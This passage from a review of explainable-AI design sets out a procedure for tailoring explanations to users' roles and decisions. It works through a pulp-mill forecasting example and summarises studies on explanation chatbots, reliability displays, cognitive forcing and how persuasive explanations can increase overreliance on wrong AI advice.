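The designer of an audience-aware explanation chooses its content and form to suit a particular user's role, knowledge and decision. The failures in earlier sections suggest a procedure with five steps:

1. Name the user and the decision. "Clinicians" is too broad, but "a night nurse deciding whether to call a doctor" is about right.
2. Collect the questions this person asks when making the decision, preferably by watching them work. Asking people which explanation they want is less reliable, because most clinicians in the cachexia study couldn't use the kind they had asked for.
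3. Choose content that answers those questions, and then a form. The model can't answer some of them, such as what a drug would do for the patient, and the explanation should make that clear.
4. Test for misreading. Ask users what the explanation means, and include some questions that it can't answer.
5. Test decisions with right and wrong advice, and compare the results with those of people who see the advice alone.

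Clinicians already use something like step 4 with patients. In a technique called teach-back, a nurse asks the patient to repeat the instructions in their own words, because many patients will say yes when asked whether they understand, even if they don't.

A single figure isn't enough for step 5. Raees and Papangelis found that some studies measure accuracy only on cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed. This focuses on the decisions that advice can change, but it still combines cases where the AI is right with cases where it is wrong. If the AI is right in 80% of disagreements, a doctor who always follows its advice scores 80% without evaluating any of it.

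The designer needs to redesign or drop an explanation that fails step 5. If staff decide just as well with the advice alone, dropping the explanation at least saves them reading time.

### One forecast explained to three people

The model at the pulp mill described earlier forecasts the Kappa value, a measure of the lignin left in the pulp. Suppose the mill wants a Kappa between 27 and 32 (the numbers here are invented). At noon Kappa is 31, and the model forecasts 34 by three o'clock, which would mean using more bleach later.

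The forecast is 4 higher than this month's average of 30. SHAP divides the difference as follows: recent Kappa readings +1.5, weaker cooking liquor (the solution that dissolves the lignin) +1.5, wetter wood chips +1.2, cooking temperature −0.4 and everything else +0.2. The chips are also wetter than 99% of those in the training data, so the forecast is less reliable than usual.

| User and decision | Explanation | What it leaves out |
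|---|---|---|
| Operator: what to check in the next hour | "Kappa will probably go above 32 by 15:00. Of the last 20 warnings like this, 14 were right. The chips are unusually wet, so this one is less certain. Check the cooking liquor first, because its strength has fallen since 11:00. The system has not changed any settings." | The SHAP scores, including the large one for recent Kappa readings |
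| Process engineer: whether to change the recipe or the chip supply this week | A graph of Kappa, liquor strength and chip moisture over the last eight hours, and five similar periods from the past year, with what the crew changed and what happened next. A note warns that these records don't prove the changes worked. | How the model weighed its inputs, and anything the sensors don't measure, such as a worn valve |
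| Data scientist: whether to retrain the model | The SHAP scores and their baseline, the readings outside the range of the training data, and past forecast errors for wet and dry chips | What to do about the pulp |

The operator's version leaves out recent Kappa readings because operators in the ABB study found their high score puzzling and because operators can't act on them. Its last sentence corrects a common belief among those operators that the model adjusts the process by itself. The advice to start with the liquor comes from the designer's knowledge of the plant. SHAP alone couldn't have supplied this advice, because it gives the liquor and recent Kappa readings the same score, and a score doesn't identify a cause.

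A designer can safely omit most of the calculation from the operator's version, but not a reason to distrust the result. The wet chips are the main such reason here, and also the detail a designer could most easily leave out by mistake, because they seem to be a matter of model quality that concerns only the data scientist.

The mill could test for misreading by asking operators whether the message shows that stronger liquor would bring Kappa back down. The message doesn't show this, although an experienced operator may know from practice that stronger liquor would work. The mill could test decisions by replaying 30 recorded forecasts, ten of them wrong, to operators who see either the whole message or only the forecast. It would then count needless adjustments and missed problems separately.

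### Trials that recorded opinions

Published trials of role-specific explanations fall well short of this last test. *Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation* (Darm, Alpturk and colleagues, 2026) presents explanations written for operators of a machine that crushes ore between two heavy rolls. A program recommends the pressure and speed of the rolls. When its recommendation changes, a fast version of SHAP divides the change among the inputs, and OpenAI's GPT-5 turns the numbers into text. In one example, the recommended pressure falls by 3 bar. The text attributes a fall of 3.5 bar to a new target that allows a coarser product, and a rise of 0.5 bar to coarser ore entering the machine.

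Two process engineers and a specialist in these machines found the texts helpful and accurate, but they skipped the detailed breakdown and looked for the recommendation. The researchers therefore put a one-sentence summary at the top. They also removed the raw SHAP values, which one expert couldn't interpret, and rounded figures such as 166.8 bar to 165. These changes probably make the text quicker to read. However, the feedback was informal, and the researchers did not measure decisions or test whether anyone would notice a bad recommendation.

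Another approach is to give every user the same short explanation and let those who want more open a second screen. Jung and colleagues (2026), in *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians*, tried this with a mock-up of a system that would recommend ventilator settings in intensive care. The first screen showed how certain the system was next to the recommendation, and warned of any highly unusual input. The second showed which of the patient's readings were available, which mattered most, and simplified rules that approximated the system's reasoning.

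Four physicians and four nurses at a German university hospital discussed the mock-up in separate groups. Both groups liked the first screen. The physicians found the second useful, but the nurses found it too detailed. The physicians chose the fullest of three versions of the list of available readings, and the nurses chose the shortest. Both groups preferred a chart of only the seven most important inputs. However, the nurses doubted that they would use it, and one physician wrote, "Which consequences should be drawn?" The physicians thought the simplified rules could mislead non-experts and objected so strongly that the researchers didn't show the rules to the nurses.

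Both the physicians and the nurses correctly answered simple questions about the screens, such as which input had an importance of 80%. Jung and colleagues did not measure treatment decisions. The physicians had taken part in earlier stages of the project and the nurses had not, so familiarity may explain some of the difference between the groups.

Job titles may also be too broad a basis for designing explanations. *CLR-voyance* (2026) collected doctors' comments on an AI that supports decisions about hospital patients. Spine specialists wanted the AI to list every possibility, and one comment equated missing something with negligence. Obesity specialists wanted the answer first and thought exhaustive tests wasted resources. A single version for "physicians" would suit only one of these groups. Mević and Krivić propose separate interfaces for the two kinds of engineer they interviewed at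 Infineon, but have not tested any.

One trial of adapted explanations did measure decisions, though it adapted the explanations to users' trust rather than their role. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) gave users reasons for the AI's answer when their trust was low and reasons against it when their trust was high. Lay people answered science questions and doctors made diagnoses. At best, the method reduced inappropriate reliance by 38% and improved accuracy by 20%. These results suggest that it helps to show people the case against the AI's advice. The text explanations in the skin disease study by Xu and colleagues gave only supporting features. However, an adaptive system has to estimate trust accurately, and it could do harm if it gave more arguments for bad advice to someone who was right to doubt it.

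### Correcting misreadings with a chatbot

People often fail to notice when an explanation doesn't contain the answer they want. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, studied this with a model that scores applications for a higher credit card limit. They used SHAP scores, counterfactuals and ICE curves, which show how the score would change as one input varies. Each method answers only some of an applicant's questions:

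| Question about one applicant | SHAP scores | Counterfactual | ICE curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which factors mattered most to this score? | Yes | No | No |
| Did this factor's present value raise or lower the score? | Yes | No | No |
| Would the score rise if this factor increased? | No | No | Yes |
| What could the applicant change to reach a score of 50? | No | Yes | Yes |

In interviews, nine lay people usually understood what each explanation showed, but when it didn't contain the answer, they tended to infer one from their own assumptions. All nine took the steepness or shape of an ICE curve as a sign of how important the factor was. Seven assumed that the factors in a counterfactual were the most important ones for the original score.

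Giving people all three explanations at once did not reliably correct these mistakes. One participant had inferred the most important factors from the ICE curves, saw that the SHAP scores seemed to match, and took this as proof that the curves could be read that way. An ordinary chatbot that answered each question with the right explanation didn't solve the problem either, because it never told people what was wrong with their first inference.

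Xuan and colleagues built a chatbot that compares each user's question with a list of what the explanation on the screen can and cannot show. If the explanation can't answer the question, the chatbot tells the user why and offers one that can. A language model interprets the question and words the reply, but the explanation software calculates the values, so the language model has less opportunity to invent them.

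The researchers tested the chatbot online with 316 people, who each saw either SHAP scores or ICE curves. One group had no chatbot, another had a version that only pointed out the explanation's limits, and a third had the full version. Participants then answered ten questions about new applicants without the chatbot. The correct answer to six of these was "cannot tell from this explanation".

| Unanswerable questions that people recognised | SHAP scores | ICE curves |
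|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that explains the limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot that also offers another explanation | 65.7% | 60.6% |

People with the full chatbot also did better on questions that the explanation could answer, so they had not simply learned to answer "cannot tell" every time. With SHAP scores, their accuracy on those questions was 80.4%, compared with 67.6% without a chatbot. However, participants had to ask at least ten questions, and those with the full chatbot spent about seven minutes talking to it, which is more time than a busy doctor may have.

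This is good evidence that the chatbot improves understanding of an explanation, but participants did not have to decide whether to follow the AI. People without the chatbot misread the explanations far more often, yet they rated them about as easy to understand as people with it did, so a company that relied on such ratings would miss the problem.

The chatbot also corrects misunderstandings about the model but not about the world. This may be enough for a credit applicant, who wants to change the model's score, but a doctor could still mistake a counterfactual for treatment advice.

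### Telling users how reliable the advice is

A user who knows when a model tends to be wrong may not need to know how it works. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) had 272 people in the US judge from census data whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year. An AI with 80% accuracy helped most of them.

To find out where this AI was weak, the researchers trained a decision tree to predict whether each of its answers would be right. The tree sorted people into groups with similar characteristics. Some participants saw how often the AI had been right for the current person's group, for example 82.5% of the time. Others saw the AI's confidence in its answer, its overall accuracy, or only the answer.

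| What participants saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's answer | 79.0% |
| The answer and the AI's overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| The answer and the AI's confidence | 82.5% |
| The answer and its accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% |

Telling people the AI's overall accuracy added almost nothing, probably because it doesn't show which answers are wrong. People who saw the AI's confidence or its accuracy on similar cases did significantly better than those who had no AI. Showing accuracy on similar cases improved results by 2.5 percentage points over showing the AI's answer alone, or one more correct decision out of 40. An ordinary confidence score did at least as well.

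Most of the benefit came from accepting good advice. Seeing either the AI's confidence score or its accuracy on similar cases roughly doubled the odds that people would follow the AI when it was right. Neither significantly changed how often they followed it when it was wrong, because two opposite effects largely cancelled out. The AI was wrong on eight of the 40 cases, and Behzad and colleagues had chosen these eight so that the information gave a warning in half of them and false reassurance in the other half. Low accuracy on similar cases cut the odds of following wrong advice by about 45%. Misleadingly high accuracy raised those odds by about 90%, and a misleadingly high confidence score nearly tripled them.

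In *Beyond Confidence Scores*, Gurney, Behzad and colleagues (2026) apply the results to medicine and describe accuracy on similar cases as especially valuable when the AI is wrong but confident. The earlier analysis doesn't support this, because in those cases people shown this accuracy were more likely to follow the wrong advice than if they had seen the answer alone. The confidence score misled people more, but the difference was not statistically significant. The participants were also lay people who, unlike most doctors, learned after every decision whether they had been right.

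Other experiments also suggest that telling users an AI's overall accuracy does little to help them, although the wording may matter. In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, people decided whether two photographs showed the same face. Their performance did not differ significantly whether the researchers called the AI's accuracy high, called it low or didn't mention it. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 175 students played clinicians and classified tissue samples. Telling students that the AI was wrong 20% of the time reduced their tendency to follow its mistakes more than telling them it was right 80% of the time. The two statements contain the same information, so this remedy requires little more than rewording.

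The way a confidence score is presented also affects how people rely on it. A score is calibrated if it matches the AI's accuracy, so that, for example, the AI is right in 70% of the cases in which its confidence is 70%. In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, Cao, Liu and Huang (2024) found that showing a calibrated score was not enough in skin cancer screening. People adjusted their reliance better when they saw the score as a frequency, such as "7 out of 10".

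Explaining an AI's uncertainty may add little to stating it. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people were less confident in their decisions when the AI was less certain. Explaining the AI's uncertainty or its verdict changed neither their confidence nor how much they said they relied on the AI.

### Probabilities or fluent text?

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, compared probabilities with text explanations in two tasks. Students chose the missing picture in a pattern of shapes in one task and answered verbal logic questions from the US law school entrance test in the other. The AI was right on six of the ten items in each task. Twenty students received each form of help. The table shows how often students accepted the AI's right answers, and how often they rejected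 a wrong answer and found the correct one themselves.

| | Puzzles: right answers accepted | Puzzles: wrong answers corrected | Logic: right answers accepted | Logic: wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer with text explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| AI's answer with probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

On the puzzles, students given probabilities corrected more than twice as many mistakes as those given text. But in the August 2026 revision of the paper, the differences between the forms of help were not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055). The comparison is also uneven, because the text came from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the probabilities from a smaller network trained on such puzzles. The two models could have made different mistakes, some of them easier to spot.

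On the logic questions, students given text explanations got 72.5% right, compared with 47.0% for those given probabilities and 48.5% for those who saw only the AI's answer. The AI itself got 60% right. Text explanations written by human experts helped less, with students getting 55.5% right.

These results fit the idea that an explanation helps when the reader can check it. A student can compare each step of a verbal argument with the question, but must translate a description of shapes back into a picture. The probabilities were also less useful for logic because the AI, ChatGPT-5, often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers. Cohen and colleagues warn that they can't identify the reason for these results because the tasks, models and explanations all differed. Even with the best explanations, students failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes.

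A smaller experiment by the same researchers separated the effect of the AI's answer from that of the explanation. 27 students solved puzzles alone, then saw the AI's answer, and finally saw an explanation, either a heatmap or a text. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the answer and stayed about the same, at 48.8%, after they saw the explanation. Their confidence barely changed after the answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 after the explanation.

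### Deciding before seeing the advice

Users can also get advice later, or only when they ask for it. Designers call such measures cognitive forcing, because they push people to think for themselves. In a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, 199 people chose how to make meals healthier with an AI's help. Some had to decide before they saw its suggestion, some had to wait for it, and others saw it only if they clicked a button. These designs significantly reduced overreliance on the AI compared with ordinary explanations, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The designs were also less helpful to people who don't enjoy demanding thought, even though these users may need them most.

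Later evidence is mixed. Srinivasan and Thomason also reduced overreliance by adding pauses only when the user's trust was high, which may annoy users less than a delay on every case. In the dermatology experiments by Xu and colleagues, deciding first had no clear benefit.

Kokje and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, found that showing advice late and only in selected cases reduced overreliance, but people also disregarded correct advice more often.

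Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how accurate the AI is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a delay reduces the share of wrong advice people follow by 10 percentage points and the share of right advice they follow by 4 points. If the AI is right on a share *a* of yes-or-no decisions, accuracy changes by 10(1 − *a*) − 4*a* points. The delay raises accuracy if the AI is right less than about 71% of the time, but lowers it by 3.3 points if the AI is right 95% of the time. A hospital might still accept that loss if following wrong advice does much more harm than rejecting right advice, as when the advice is to give a dangerous drug.

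Having users decide before they see the recommendation also conflicts with what they ask for. The experts in the ore-crushing study wanted the recommendation at the very top, where it is most likely to influence an operator who hasn't yet formed an opinion. A designer could perhaps satisfy both aims by asking for a quick first judgement only in important cases.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that accuracy improves when the person and the AI judge a case independently and a rule then combines their answers. Because the person doesn't see the AI's advice, the decision itself doesn't require an explanation.

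Cohen and colleagues calculated how accurate answers to the picture puzzles would have been under a related rule, which accepted the AI's answer if its most likely option was far enough ahead of the next and otherwise kept the student's. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, compared with 60.5% when the same students used the probabilities themselves. The researchers applied the rule to answers they already had, so it needs a test on new people. In a hospital, someone would also have to take responsibility when the rule replaced a doctor's diagnosis with the AI's.

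### Does tailoring make wrong advice more persuasive?

Rewriting an explanation for its audience makes it easier to read but no more faithful to the model. The new version may be less faithful, because every simplification leaves something out and a language model can add claims that the original scores don't support. Darm and colleagues reduce this risk by basing the text on scores from the program that makes the recommendation. The text could still be worded wrongly, and even an accurate text could accompany a bad recommendation.

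Several experiments suggest that better-written explanations can increase overreliance. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people followed the AI more often when a language model explained its predictions in a persuasive or story-like way. Much of the increase came from cases where the prediction was wrong, and accuracy did not meaningfully change. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* that explanations raised medical students' accuracy by 6.3 points when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong.

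A doctor can check a citation, which seems to make it a better kind of explanation, but it may reassure people more than it prompts them to check. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) describes 46 physicians who made 736 decisions with and without a language model. The model improved their accuracy, and its answers were more often right when citations supported them. But physicians were also less able to reject a wrong answer when they thought the citations supported it.

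Explanations can be tailored to their audience without being persuasive. In the pulp example, the operator's message includes the number of past false alarms and a reason to doubt the current warning. But a company that chooses between versions by asking users which they like has little reason to keep such sentences, especially if it also wants them to use the product more.

User preferences are sometimes a good guide to which explanations work. In the logic task, the text explanations, which students rated clearest, also led to the best decisions. But in the income experiment, people decided better with information about reliability without reporting that they understood the AI any better. Mević and Krivić cite 2024 research by Robert Nimmo and colleagues that found tensions between the explanations users prefer and those that work. A designer who has only users' ratings therefore can't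 tell which explanations improve decisions.
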